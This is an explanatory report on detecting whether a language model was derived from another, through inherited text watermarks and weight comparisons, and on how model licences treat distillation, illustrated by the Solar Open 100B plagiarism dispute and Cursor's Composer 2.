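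Developers first designed text watermarks to identify AI-generated passages. In one common scheme, software combines the last few tokens with a secret key and uses the result to pick a "green list", a random quarter or half of the vocabulary. It then makes the model slightly more likely to choose a green token. Because the list changes with the preceding tokens, readers don't notice the bias, but anyone with the key can count the green tokens and find more than chance would produce.

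*Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when someone trains a model on watermarked text. It calls a watermark radioactive if it leaves a detectable trace in the trained model. The researchers had a Llama 2 chat model write 100,000 watermarked instructions and answers, about 14 million tokens. They then fine-tuned the original 7-billion-weight Llama on datasets of that size, with the watermarked share ranging from 0 to 100%.

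The ordinary watermark detector didn't work on the student's text because the trace was too faint. A student can learn to prefer a green token only when it follows a token combination that occurred in the training data, so the researchers concentrated on those combinations. When they could see the student's probabilities, they fed it marked text and checked how often it predicted green tokens. When they could see only its replies, they scored only the tokens that followed combinations common in the teacher's marked text.

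The table shows the smallest marked share at which each version of the test gave strong evidence.

| What the owner can see | Owner has the texts used in training | Owner has only other marked answers |
|---|---|---|
| The suspect's probabilities | 1% (*p* below 10<sup>-30</sup>) | 5% (*p* below 10<sup>-5</sup>) |
| Only the suspect's replies | 1% (*p* below 10<sup>-10</sup>) | 10% (*p* below 10<sup>-5</sup>) |

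The test can produce false positives if the prompts contain marked text, because any model may repeat green tokens from its prompt. When Sander and colleagues ran the replies-only test without excluding these repeats, the average p-value for models that had never trained on marked data was below 10<sup>-30</sup>. Excluding the repeats raised the average to 0.42, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

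### Choosing tokens that a student will learn

The green-list scheme boosts every green token equally, even those that fit the sentence poorly, so a mark strong enough for a student to inherit can damage the answers. Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, try to boost only the tokens a student would learn the most from. Despite its name, their method plants a watermark in the sense used here.

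The owner doesn't know which student someone will train, so a small proxy model stands in for it. Before the teacher picks each token, the proxy gives every possible token *t* a probability *q<sub>t</sub>*. If *S* is the green list and *L* the proxy's total probability for green tokens, the method changes the teacher's score for *t* in proportion to

$$\Delta_t = q_t\left(\mathbb{1}[t \in S] - L\right), \qquad L = \sum_{i \in S} q_i$$

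This estimates how much training the proxy on token *t* would raise *L*. An exact calculation would need a separate pass through the proxy for every token in the vocabulary. Xu and colleagues avoid these passes by assuming that training affects the scores of different tokens about equally strongly and independently. The assumption holds exactly if training changes only the proxy's last layer.

Suppose the proxy gives four words these probabilities: "so" (0.50) and "ergo" (0.01), which are green, and "thus" (0.40) and "hence" (0.09), which are not. *L* is then 0.51. The adjustment is +0.245 for "so", +0.005 for "ergo", −0.204 for "thus" and −0.046 for "hence". The ordinary scheme would have boosted "ergo" as much as "so".

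To test a suspect, the owner collects *n* passages that all end in different token pairs and measures *g*, the average probability that the suspect continues with a green token. With replies only, *g* is the share of sampled tokens that are green. The null hypothesis is that the suspect's output is independent of the key. If it is true, *g* should be close to γ, the green share of the vocabulary, which is 0.5 in these experiments. For a *g* above γ, the p-value is

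$$p = e^{-2n(g-\gamma)^2}$$

If a suspect chooses green tokens 52% of the time, 1,000 passages give a p-value of 0.45, which is no evidence, while 10,000 give 0.0003. The formula is an upper bound, so false positives should be rarer than it indicates, and they were in 100 trials with students of the unmarked teacher.

On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the new method lowered the p-value from 0.09 to 0.01 at the same teacher accuracy. That is still weak support for an accusation, because one in a hundred unrelated models could produce such a result. In the most realistic setting, the owner saw only replies, lacked the training texts, and used a Qwen proxy for a Llama student. The method detected 55% of students with no false positives, compared with 24% for the green-list scheme.

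The teacher's accuracy in that comparison was about 67% with either mark. It was around 80% with a milder version of the new mark and around 40% with a much stronger one, which also caused more mistakes and repetition. The method also gave stronger evidence for a given loss of quality on OASST1, a set of conversations, and MBPP, a set of short programming tasks. On MBPP, the advantage disappeared when the owner tested with the exact texts used in training.

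Few owners would accept such losses for all their customers. Xu and colleagues expect owners to mark only answers to requests that look like an attempt to copy the model. This choice also affects which models can inherit the mark.

### A mark in sentence structure

In *The Shape of Ownership*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) put the mark in how sentences are built instead of which words they contain. With their method, PROSE, the owner picks a subject such as maths and writes private templates for the last sentence of an answer. A maths template might specify how the sentence relates a calculation to its result. The notation for these templates records how ideas relate, not their wording, so a paraphrase can still match.

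The owner then fine-tunes P on an equal mix of ordinary answers and answers that follow the templates. In one experiment, the marked model followed a template in 98 of 100 maths answers and in none of 500 answers to questions from five other benchmarks.

To test a suspect, the owner asks 100 new questions on the marked subject and counts the matches. Sun and colleagues estimated that an unmarked model matches by accident at most 2.95% of the time. For a false positive rate of at most 0.1%, the threshold is

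$$\tau = \left\lceil 100 \times 0.0295 + \sqrt{\frac{100}{2}\ln 1000}\,\right\rceil = 22$$

Researchers trained student models on 1,000 examples each and varied how many were maths questions. With 50 maths examples, or 5%, the student followed a template in 57 of 100 answers, far above the threshold. With larger shares, the count levelled off at around 90. With no maths examples, the test detected no mark. Five other planted marks, one of them a green-list watermark limited to maths, failed at every share.

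The 5% figure is less general than it sounds, because the marked teacher answered all the maths questions in the student's training set. A developer who mixed 50 of P's maths answers with 5,000 from other sources might get a student that rarely uses the templates.

PROSE also catches more kinds of model than the other marks. The owner trains it into P's weights, so a modified copy such as suspect A inherits it too, and a positive result doesn't show whether the suspect is a copy or a student. By contrast, software usually adds green-list marks while P is generating text, so anyone who has P's weights can run the model without them.

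### How much marked text it takes

In the largest experiment so far, Chang, Elsahar and colleagues at Meta (2026, *Watermark Basins*) trained 1,200 students with 24 architectures on marked maths answers. Their ownership test needs only a suspect's replies. It computes how the weights of a small reference model would have to change to make those replies more likely, and does the same for P's answers under the real key and under 999 decoy keys. It then removes the changes that unmarked models have in common and ranks the keys by how closely their changes match the suspect's. If the real key ranks first, the p-value is 0.001.

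At that level, the test detected 79% of students when the watermark depended on one preceding token and 45% when it depended on three. The replies-only test from Sander and colleagues detected 29% and 1.3%, respectively.

The researchers also varied how many of the 1,900 training examples were marked, filling the rest with unmarked answers from the same teacher. With a three-token watermark and a 1% false positive rate, detection was no better than chance when up to 10% of the examples were marked, and exceeded 90% once 75% were. The test flagged none of 50 students trained only on unmarked answers. It therefore detects the mark rather than the teacher's style, and would miss a student that learned from P before the owner introduced the mark.

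Sander and colleagues found strong evidence at 10% from replies alone, but 10% of their data was about 10,000 examples, compared with 190 here. They also used a watermark that distorts the teacher's word choices more. The amount of marked text probably matters as well as its share, and so does the training method. In the Meta experiments, detection rose from 16% to 100% as the number of weights fine-tuning could adjust increased. An owner therefore can't infer the share of P's answers in the training data from a p-value.

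Detection also depends on the test questions. For one group of student models, it was 83% with questions from the dataset used in training, 10% with GSM8K questions, 4% with programming and 1% with chat. Chang and colleagues warn that a negative result in one subject doesn't rule out that a model is derived. Later training on other data can also weaken marks of this kind.

### Customers, downloaders and students of students

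The mark stays in the text of P's answers no matter who has them, but owners have in mind a customer who collects the answers in breach of the terms of service and trains a student model on them.

Anthropic began watermarking the text of its Claude models in 2026 to comply with the EU's AI Act. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the mark applies worldwide, including through cloud partners, and remains when someone copies and pastes the text. Public datasets and web pages will therefore contain more and more marked answers. A developer who pays for human work can also receive marked answers, since some crowd workers use chatbots to do their tasks, as Sander and colleagues note.

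A model's mark can appear in text that someone else originally wrote. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that a translation by Claude carries the mark because Claude chooses every word. A developer who trains a model on novels that Claude translated could therefore pass the mark on to it without using any answers that Claude composed.

Anthropic presents its watermark as a way of checking text, not models. But the watermark is a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, and students (models trained on another model's outputs) can inherit that kind of mark. At a 1% false positive rate, Chang and colleagues detected all 50 students of a teacher with a one-token SynthID watermark, and 96% of those whose teacher had a three-token one.

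A student of a student is a harder case, because the main experiments described here all trained students directly on the teacher's text. In the closest measurement, from *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025), a second model paraphrased 250 marked passages, and detection fell from 82% to between 5 and 7%, at a false positive rate of about 1%. This shows how easily paraphrasing removes a mark from text, but not whether the mark would survive a second round of training.

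A green-list mark would probably fade quickly from one student to the next. Suppose the teacher chooses green tokens 70% of the time and its student 52%, so the student inherits a tenth of the excess over 50%. If a second student inherits a tenth of what remains, it will choose green tokens 50.2% of the time. By the formula above, a p-value of 0.0003 would then require a million passages instead of 10,000. PROSE might last longer, because its students used the templates in about 90% of maths answers when they had enough maths examples. A second student would therefore learn from text marked almost as heavily as the original.

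### Could any evidence separate C from D?

C's developer trained it on P's answers on purpose, while D picked up some from a public dataset. The strength of the signal helps distinguish these cases. P's answers could easily make up less than 1% of a large web dataset, below the smallest non-zero share that Sander and colleagues tested. In their tests, when the owner had only the suspect's replies and none of its training texts, strong evidence required a share of about 10%. A clear positive result under those conditions therefore suggests heavy exposure, which fits C better than D.

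A developer can train heavily on P's answers and still be innocent. Someone could publish a dataset made up entirely of P's answers, and another developer could fine-tune only on that dataset without ever using P. The resulting model might be identical to one trained by the customer who collected the answers.

Testing different sets of answers separately could give better evidence. Sander and colleagues trained a student on 5% marked data and varied the share of the owner's test texts included in its training. The typical p-value was about 10<sup>-6</sup> when 0.1% of the test texts were included and below 10<sup>-30</sup> when 10% were. An owner who keeps records could run the test separately on the answers sent to a suspicious account, P's answers in public datasets, and new answers. A much stronger result for the account's answers would point to C, and a stronger result for the public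 ones would point to D.

This comparison fails if the collector spreads the requests over many accounts or buys access through resellers, which Chang and colleagues describe as common practice. It also fails if the owner hasn't kept the answers.

The owner could also mark only the answers to suspicious requests, as Xu and colleagues suggest. Conversations posted by ordinary users would then carry no mark, and D should test negative. If the owner used a different key for each suspicious account, a match would identify the account that received the answers, although its holder might have sold or published them before anyone trained a model. Anthropic says its watermark can't be traced to a person, an organisation or a chat, so it can't be used this way.

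### What a positive result establishes

Rejecting the null hypothesis shows that the suspect's output depends on the owner's key. Chang and colleagues conclude that the suspect "was trained on the teacher's keyed text". That is the most likely explanation, but a model trained on a student's outputs could also depend on the key without being trained on the teacher's text. A service that secretly forwards its users' questions to P could also produce output that depends on the key, without any training. An examiner with the suspect's weights can rule out forwarding by running the model separately.

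With those exceptions, a positive result is good evidence that a model was exposed to P's outputs, and better evidence than a resemblance in style. It doesn't show who collected the outputs or what terms, if any, that person had accepted. For C and D, those facts have to come from account logs, payment records and the history of the dataset.

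## Does rebuilding a published architecture make a model derived?

Suspect E has P's published architecture but new weights, and none of the definitions compared earlier counts it as derived. Developers of such models still face accusations of copying, partly because some comparisons give high scores to any two models with similar designs.

### Design, code and weights

A published model usually consists of several files. A configuration file records the design, such as the number and width of the layers. The code carries out the calculations using weights that it loads from separate, much larger files. A developer who replaces the weights with new random values still has a network of the same shape, but it produces nonsense until someone trains it.

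Copying a model's weights without its design is harder than copying the design without the weights, because weights only work in a network they fit. A copied model therefore usually shares much of the original's design, so a shared design is a reason to investigate further but only weak evidence of copying.

An early dispute of this kind concerned Yi-34B, which the Chinese company 01.AI released in November 2023. Outside developers noticed that it had the same architecture as Meta's Llama, except that two kinds of tensor had different names. A tensor's name is a label that the code uses to find a block of weights. Renaming a tensor doesn't change what the model computes, but it stops tools written for Llama from loading the model and makes the resemblance harder to notice. 01.AI had trained Yi's weights separately, and it agreed to restore Llama's names. The remaining complaint was that it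 had not given Llama enough credit.

Comparing configuration files, tensor names or code can't distinguish E from a copy of P, but the permutation test can, because it detects traces of random initialisation, which isn't part of a design. Zhu and colleagues developed the test for models with the same architecture, so it can't be detecting a shared design. On their 210 pairs of Llama-architecture models, a test that treated a shared architecture as derivation would flag every pair and be wrong about 141. The researchers chose these models because they share a design, so the error rate would be different in another collection.

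### The accusation against Solar Open 100B

In January 2026, a comparison of weights also produced a false alarm about Solar Open 100B. The South Korean company Upstage had built the model for the government competition that later eliminated Naver over its vision encoder. Solar is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them.

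On 1 January, Ko Seok-hyun, chief executive of the Korean startup Sionic AI, claimed that Solar was derived from GLM-4.5-Air, a model from China's Zhipu AI. Ko had compared the two models' LayerNorm weights, which rescale signals inside the network, and found them 96.8% similar in certain sections, according to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*. If Ko was right, Upstage had broken the competition's rule that entrants train their models from scratch. The first evaluation was due to start on 5 January.

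Upstage's chief executive, Sung Hoon Kim, responded the next day with a briefing for about 70 people from industry and government, which about 2,000 others watched online. Digital Today reported that Kim disclosed training logs and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. This was the most relevant evidence in Upstage's defence. The earliest checkpoints should resemble GLM most closely if Upstage started from GLM's weights, but should be able to do almost nothing if it started from random values. Faking a consistent series of checkpoints would be much harder than denying the claim, although a one-day briefing is not a full audit.

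Kim's other arguments were weaker. Kim said that the weights Ko had compared made up only about 0.0004% of the model. That is about right, since two sets of 4,096 weights in each of 48 layers come to 393,216 out of 102.6 billion. But Kim also said this showed that the other 99.9996% were completely different from other models. Ko's comparison did not examine those weights, so it could not show that.

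Kim also rejected a claim that Solar had reused another model's tokenizer, the software that divides text into tokens. About 80,000 of Solar's 196,000 vocabulary items, or 41%, also appear in the other model's vocabulary. Kim said that tokenizers from the same family usually share more than 70%. Measured as a share of the other model's roughly 150,000 items, the overlap is 53%, which is still below 70%. But comparing tokenizers doesn't show whether the weights are copied, because a developer can train a new model with an old tokenizer or give a copied model a new one.

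Some of the accusations concerned code. Kim said that Upstage had used parts of an open-source Hugging Face codebase to make Solar easier to run, as the Apache 2.0 licence allows, and had corrected the wording that credited the source. For example, the opening lines of Solar's code credited the standard version of GLM-4, but an anonymous commenter on Hugging Face thought the code looked more like the file for GLM-4's mixture-of-experts version (*关于Solar-Open-100B模型源码注释引用来源的疑问*, "Doubts about the source cited in Solar-Open-100B's code comments"). Even if the commenter was right, crediting the wrong file is not evidence that Upstage copied weights.

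On 3 January, Ko apologised for publicising the allegation before doing further internal checks and cross-verification.

### Why unrelated models score 0.96

Solar and GLM use a version of LayerNorm that divides the signals *x* by their overall size and then multiplies each one by its own weight, called a gain:

$$y_i = \gamma_i\,\frac{x_i}{\mathrm{RMS}(x)}$$

RMS is the root mean square of the signals, and γ<sub>i</sub> is the gain. Developers normally set every gain to 1 before training instead of drawing it at random. Two unrelated models therefore start with identical gains, unlike most of their other weights. Training changes the gains, but they mostly stay positive and fairly close to their average.

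This is enough to produce a high cosine similarity. Take two sets of four gains, (1.2, 0.8, 1.2, 0.8) and (1.2, 1.2, 0.8, 0.8). Both have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and a high value in one set doesn't make a high value at the same position in the other any more likely. The cosine is the sum of the products at each position, divided by the lengths of the two vectors:

$$\cos = \frac{1.44 + 0.96 + 0.96 + 0.64}{\sqrt{4.16} \times \sqrt{4.16}} = \frac{1}{1.04} \approx 0.96$$

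Subtracting the mean first leaves (0.2, −0.2, 0.2, −0.2) and (0.2, 0.2, −0.2, −0.2). The products now cancel and the correlation is 0, so the 0.96 came entirely from the shared mean.

More generally, let *r* be the correlation between two sets of gains, and let *c<sub>a</sub>* and *c<sub>b</sub>* be their standard deviations divided by their means. Then

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{1 + r\,c_a c_b}{\sqrt{(1 + c_a^2)(1 + c_b^2)}}$$

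If both relative spreads are 0.2, the cosine is 1 for identical patterns, 0.96 for unrelated ones and 0.92 for exactly opposite ones. A score of 96.8% is therefore close to what unrelated gains would produce, even though it looks like a near-perfect match. The gains don't have to average 1 for this to hold, because multiplying all of them by the same number doesn't change the cosine. After training, GLM's gains averaged about 1.0 and Solar's between 0.3 and 0.4.

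Most other kinds of weight in a language model include both positive and negative values, so their cosine similarity between two unrelated models is close to zero. The same score can therefore be strong evidence when computed on one kind of weight and worthless when computed on another.

Ko's company, Sionic AI, later published a corrected analysis, *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*. It gives the original similarity as 0.99, not the 96.8% in press reports, and adds two models for comparison: INTELLECT-3, a known fine-tune of GLM-4.5-Air, and Microsoft's independently developed Phi-3.5-MoE.

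| Pair | Cosine similarity | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Solar and GLM | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| INTELLECT-3 and GLM | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Phi and Solar | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Phi and GLM | 0.99 | 0.02 |

Solar was at least as similar to Phi as to GLM by the original measure. The correlation clearly separates the pair containing the known fine-tune, INTELLECT-3, from the other pairs. Fine-tuning changed more than 90% of INTELLECT-3's gains in the first three layers, though only by tiny amounts, so its developers had not simply left them frozen.

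Sionic AI also compared every layer of Solar with every layer of GLM. In a copy, each layer should resemble its counterpart much more than it resembles the others. The average cosine was 0.950 for layers in the same position and 0.940 for the rest, and the correlations were about 0.01 in both cases. There was also no sign of a match between layers in shifted positions. Some of the published figures are inconsistent. The cosines for layers in the same position are reported to range from 0.94 to 0.99 with a standard deviation of only 0.0012, which is impossible for 47 layers. However, all the reported correlations are close to zero.

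Shuffling the gains, as in the permutation test, would have shown the original mistake. Shuffling keeps their mean and spread the same, so the cosine for the shuffled gains would also have been about 0.95, similar to the real score.

A correlation near zero doesn't prove that two models are unrelated. Someone who copied a model could erase this evidence without changing the model's outputs by multiplying each gain into the weights that follow it and resetting the gain to 1. Sionic AI concludes only that LayerNorm weights can't show whether Solar is derived from GLM, and it recommends fingerprints that use more of the model. The case for Solar's independence therefore rests mainly on Upstage's training records and the lack of valid evidence against it.

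### South Korea's "from scratch" rule

In its guidance for the competition, the Ministry of Science and ICT asked for a domestic model whose developers had done everything from design to pre-training, and it excluded fine-tuned versions of foreign models. After the first round, the ministry described "initializing weights and then training while developing an AI model" as the basic condition for independence, according to Digital Today's *From scratch debate shakes Korea's sovereign AI foundation model project*. BizHankook's *'White Apron' Naver Eliminated* quotes Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung comparing the use of existing weights to "free-riding" on someone else's learning.

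Kim had interpreted the rule similarly at the briefing. In Kim's view, a developer working from scratch may borrow ideas for the architecture and the style of the inference code, which runs a finished model, but may not use another model's trained weights unchanged.

The ministry accepted Solar. In the briefing transcript published by Inven Global, it said that every team except Naver had met two requirements: designing the model directly and training its weights. Some experts had criticised how Upstage and SK Telecom, another contestant, credited their sources. The ministry treated this as an ethical shortcoming, not a technical defect that would affect whether they passed.

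The ministry can't have applied the design requirement strictly enough to exclude a borrowed architecture, though the wording might suggest that. In its *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026), Upstage says it compared its settings with those of four other developers' models, including GLM-4.5 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Solar sends each token to 8 of 128 experts plus one that every token uses, and Upstage chose this arrangement partly because it was close to those two models' "proven designs". Solar also differs from GLM-4.5 in some ways. For example, it uses experts throughout, while GLM-4.5 starts with ordinary layers that have no separate experts. Upstage tested several of these choices on a prototype with 10 billion weights. In practice, a team could meet the design requirement by choosing, testing and combining published ideas.

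These differences don't prove that Solar's weights are independent, since a copier can change a model's design too. Upstage's earlier SOLAR-10.7B, the expanded model that *modelDNA* failed to match, is an example. The training run is again the stronger evidence. Upstage planned to train Solar on 20 trillion tokens within three months, using 480 Nvidia B200 chips.

Neither requirement covers where the training data come from. Upstage generated 4.5 trillion tokens of synthetic pre-training data, partly with other machine-learning models. This is common practice and doesn't suggest that Upstage copied GLM. But a model trained this way can satisfy the rule on weights and still be an output-trained model.

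Asia Business Daily's *Independent K-Architecture Is Not Easy* describes a debate after the first round over a stricter rule, which would have required teams that receive large amounts of public money and computing power to invent their own architecture. Opponents said this was unrealistic for latecomers when so many open models build on proven American and Chinese designs. Digital Today's *Dokpamo second round begins* reported that one newcomer, Motif Technologies, promoted its "pure independent design", which borrowed no structure from foreign open-source models.

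Independence in this sense is hard to verify. Raschka's *A Few Notable Open-Weight Models This Week* describes Motif-3-Beta as "somewhat based on DeepSeek V4", with a new attention component inspired by an earlier method. Upstage's Solar Open 2 uses another developer's Kimi Delta Attention. Judging in the second round focused less on originality and more on usefulness, according to Money Today (2026). Money Today's *National Representative AI Second Selection* (2026) reported in August that Upstage passed and Motif did not, but this doesn't show that the originality of either design decided the result.

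### Should an ownership test include architecture?

If the test covered architecture, almost every language model would count as derived, since most build on the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017, and on one another's improvements to it. An owner who publishes a design in a technical paper can also expect others to build it. E's developer still had to pay for training.

It is also hard to calculate a p-value for a coincidence in design, because the p-values for weights rely on random initial values and developers don't choose designs at random. GLM-4.5-Air, Solar and Phi-3.5-MoE all pass 4,096 signals from layer to layer, but nobody knows how likely three separate teams are to choose that number. Hardware, published experiments and the wish to work with existing software can lead developers to the same choice. A very unusual combination of settings might show that someone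 had read P's configuration file, but it couldn't show that they had used P's weights.

The argument for checking design and code is that an independently trained model can still involve wrongdoing. E's developer might have copied P's code without the credit its licence requires, or obtained an unpublished design from a former employee of P's owner. A comparison of weights would detect neither. Whether the law protects a design is a separate question, which a Chinese court has considered in a ruling on model structure and parameters. A funder might also care about originality for its own sake, as some people who wanted a Korean architecture did.

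An examiner can address these concerns in a separate check, without calling E derived. The examiner would compare the code and configuration files, list what matches, and check whether the developer credited the source and followed its licence. Two developers who adapted the same file from a public library will have similar code even if neither has seen the other's, so the examiner should look for a common source before concluding that one copied from the other.

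Developers could prevent some disputes by stating exactly what they borrowed. Marin, an open project that documents how it trains its models, describes fixing an unstable training run through "a switch to the Qwen3 32B backbone". "Backbone" can mean either an architecture or a set of trained weights, so the phrase alone doesn't show which one Marin took from Qwen. An examiner can test a more specific claim, such as "Qwen3's architecture, with our own weights".

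## What do licences and the law count as a derived model?

A positive ownership test gives P's owner a legal claim only if the suspect's developer broke a rule. Licences, contracts and statutes define derivation in different ways. Some definitions include relationships that no test can detect, and some exclude relationships that are easy to detect.

### What the licences cover

A licence for an open-weight model usually lets people copy and modify the model on certain conditions. The licence's definition of a derived model determines which later models must meet those conditions.

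Meta's *LLAMA 4 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* (2025) took effect on 5 April 2025. Anyone who distributes Llama 4, a derivative work of it, or another AI model that contains any part of it must include a copy of the agreement and display the words "Built with Llama". Developers who use Llama 4 or its outputs to create, train or improve another model must also begin that model's name with "Llama" if they distribute it. This naming rule sets no minimum amount of use, and it applies whether or not the developer meant to imitate Llama.

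Meta's *LLAMA 2 Community License* banned the use of Llama 2's outputs to improve any large language model other than Llama 2 and its derivatives. The naming rule had replaced this ban by the time of the *Llama 3.2 Community License*. Each licence applies to its own release, so someone who trains a model on Llama 2's outputs today still has to follow the older rule.

Google's rules also depend on the version of Gemma. The *Gemma Terms of Use*, last modified on 1 April 2026, cover the models that came before Gemma 4. They define "Model Derivatives" as modifications of Gemma, works based on it, and any other model made to perform similarly by transferring patterns from Gemma's weights or outputs. The definition explicitly includes transfer through training on synthetic data from Gemma. Outputs are not Model Derivatives, and Google claims no rights in them.

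Gemma 4 is the first Gemma model under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence, according to Google's *Gemma 4* (2026). Apache 2.0 allows commercial use, modification and redistribution as long as developers keep the existing notices and mark the files they changed. It has no rule about outputs. A student trained on Gemma 3's answers is a Model Derivative, but a student trained the same way on Gemma 4's answers therefore has no licence conditions to meet.

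The consequences of a breach differ too. If Google terminates the agreement, the developer must delete all Model Derivatives, including students. Meta's licence requires the developer to delete only the Llama materials. A student with its own initialisation contains none of those materials, so its developer could apparently keep it.

Upstage's Solar licence (2026) has a naming rule like Meta's for any "Derivative Work" that is an AI model "created, trained, fine-tuned, or otherwise improved" using Solar. The model's name must begin with "Solar", and its documentation must include "Built with Solar". A fine-tuned copy clearly qualifies, but a student model trained on Solar's answers might not. Its developer used Solar to train it, but it must also be a "Derivative Work". That term comes from Apache 2.0, whose provisions Upstage (2026) says it basically adopted. Apache 2.0 uses the term for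 works based on or derived from the original, and it was written for software, not for training one model on another's answers.

Two naming rules can also conflict. If a developer fine-tuned Solar on answers from Llama 4 and released the result, its name would have to begin with both "Solar" and "Llama".

The Korean competition described earlier shows how much licences vary even among similar projects. Its four remaining teams had all published their weights by the end of July 2026, but on different terms (서, 2026, *750B 초거대부터 최대 처리 토큰 수 100만개까지…'독파모 4강' 스펙 비교*). SK Telecom and LG used Apache 2.0, and LG had switched to it from its own licence. Upstage kept the Solar licence for Solar Open 2. Motif Technologies required written permission for any commercial use.

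Companies that keep their weights private don't need rules about modified copies, because their customers never receive the weights. Instead, they restrict how customers use the model's answers. *Output derivatives clause* (Duan, 2025) points out that some service agreements explicitly prohibit distillation. Moming Duan also wrote ModelGo, a set of licences specifically for AI models.

The table shows which later models and uses each text covers. "Yes" means that the licence's conditions apply, not that it forbids the use.

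| Licence or contract | Modified weights | Merges | Distillation | Other use of outputs | Architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 licence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it improves another model | Code only |
| Gemma terms (before Gemma 4) | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the aim is similar performance | No | No |
| MIT and Apache 2.0 | Yes | Yes | No | No | Code only |
| Solar licence | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | Code only |
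| ModelGo share-alike licence (2026 version) | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the aim is similar behaviour | No | Listed as part of the model |
| Closed service with a ban on distillation | Customers don't receive weights | Customers don't receive weights | Forbidden | Depends on the agreement | Customers don't receive it |

The OpenRAIL licences, which allow wide use but forbid certain harmful applications, define derivatives to include distilled models, as Gemma's older terms do. Duan's resubmission of the *ModelGo Attribution License* (2025) lists OpenRAIL and Gemma among the well-known licences whose definitions cover distillation.

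Suspect D, the model that picked up some of P's answers by accident, would fall outside Gemma's definition because its developer wasn't trying to make it perform like P. Under Llama's wording, the developer's purpose would not matter. Almost none of these texts cover Suspect E, the reimplementation, unless its developer copied code. ModelGo lists "the model architecture" as part of the licensed model, but this may have little effect if the law doesn't protect the architecture.

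### The ModelGo debate

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) maintains the Open Source Definition, which lists the conditions a licence must meet to count as open source, and reviews new licences on a public mailing list. In 2025, Duan submitted three ModelGo licences for review. Two were permissive, like Apache 2.0. The third, MG-BY-SA, was share-alike, so anyone who distributed a derived model would have to release it under the same licence.

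All three originally had a single category, "Derivative Materials", which covered both modified copies of a model and new models trained on its outputs to behave similarly. In December, the OSI board member Josh Berkus asked the mailing list whether such a clause was compatible with the Open Source Definition, and whether it could have any effect under copyright law. He noted that an owner might see distillation as copying even if the law did not.

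The lawyer Pamela Chestek objected that material based on a model's outputs should not count as derivative in the copyright sense. Duan agreed to remove distillation from the two permissive licences.

Another objection concerned the ninth condition of the Open Source Definition, which says that a licence must not restrict other software. In *Distillation and OSS Licensing*, a discussion on the OSI's forum, one participant compared the clause to graphics software whose maker sets conditions on every image users create with it, which nobody would accept as open source. Another replied that the clause was much narrower, because it would apply only to a new model that depends on the licensed one, and only if the developer had accepted the condition when downloading the original.

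That reply is a better argument that the clause is fair than that it is compatible with the definition. Someone who knowingly accepts a condition has less reason to complain about it, but a student model with its own weights is still other software.

Duan withdrew the share-alike licence in December 2025, partly because there was "no reliable way to verify whether distillation has actually occurred". Duan also doubted that a share-alike rule would achieve much. In ordinary software projects, users often send improvements back to the developers, but people who fine-tune a model usually adapt it to their own needs and have little reason to contribute the result.

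Duan's point about verification is still mostly right, even though SCOUT and DistillDetect have come out since, because later training can hide a student model's original teacher. Most watermarks don't help the owner of an open-weight model either, since anyone with the weights can run the model without the watermark.

In April 2026, Duan published a new version of MG-BY-SA, which *Output derivatives clause* (Duan, 2026) describes as an attempt to deal with distillation separately. "Derivative Materials" now covers only changes to the model itself, while "Extracted Models" covers models created from the original model's outputs to achieve similar behaviour. Developers who distribute either kind must use the same licence. They must also label a modified model as modified and give the date, or label an extracted model as created from the original's outputs.

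Duan accepts that this version doesn't fit the Open Source Definition and suggests it for developers who want models distilled from theirs to stay open. The split makes the licence easier to apply, because an owner can say which relationship is in dispute and look for the matching evidence. But it doesn't make distillation easier to prove, and the same main obligation still applies to both kinds of model.

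### Composer 2 and the missing credit

Duan cited Cursor's Composer 2 as one reason for the new version. But Composer 2 was a modified copy, so a rule about outputs would not have affected it.

Cursor, which makes a popular AI coding tool, launched Composer 2 in March 2026 without mentioning that the model had started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Within hours, a developer called Fynn routed the tool's traffic through a debugging server and found a model name containing "kimi-k2p5-rl", according to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*. Cursor soon confirmed the connection, and its co-founder Aman Sanger said it was a mistake to leave Kimi out of the announcement.

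According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company compared possible base models on their knowledge of code, among other things, and chose Kimi K2.5. It then continued pre-training the model on mostly code, and used reinforcement learning on realistic programming tasks.

Moonshot said that Cursor had used Kimi through an authorised commercial partnership with Fireworks AI, a company that hosts models. The dispute was about whether Cursor should have given credit.

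Kimi K2.5 has a modified version of the permissive MIT licence. Under the modification, which Moonshot AI (2025) introduced with the earlier Kimi K2, a commercial product that uses the model or a derivative work must prominently display the model's name if it has more than 100 million monthly users or more than 20 million US dollars in monthly revenue. VentureBeat suggested that Cursor may not have met the attribution requirements at first. Whether Cursor broke the licence depends on its revenue and on whether the terms of the Fireworks partnership replaced those of the public licence.

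The amount of retraining made no difference to this question. Cursor's Lee Robinson said that about a quarter of the total compute came from the Kimi base and the rest from Cursor's own training. Cursor therefore used about three times the base model's compute, or nine times the European Commission's one-third threshold. The Commission's criterion would indicate that Cursor is the provider of a new model, but Moonshot's condition sets no amount of retraining after which a model stops being a derivative work.

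*Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Cursor's Composer 2.5 also started from Kimi K2.5. Moonshot has made its terms stricter with Kimi K3. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, explains that the new licence requires some companies to sign a separate agreement before they use the model or its derivatives commercially. The rule covers companies that sell access to models and have revenue of more than 20 million dollars over 12 months.

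### Copyright in weights and outputs

Copyright matters to all these licences because it applies to everyone. If copyright protects P's weights, anyone who copies them needs permission, even someone who found a leaked file and never saw the licence. If it doesn't, the licence may be only a contract between P's owner and the people who accepted it.

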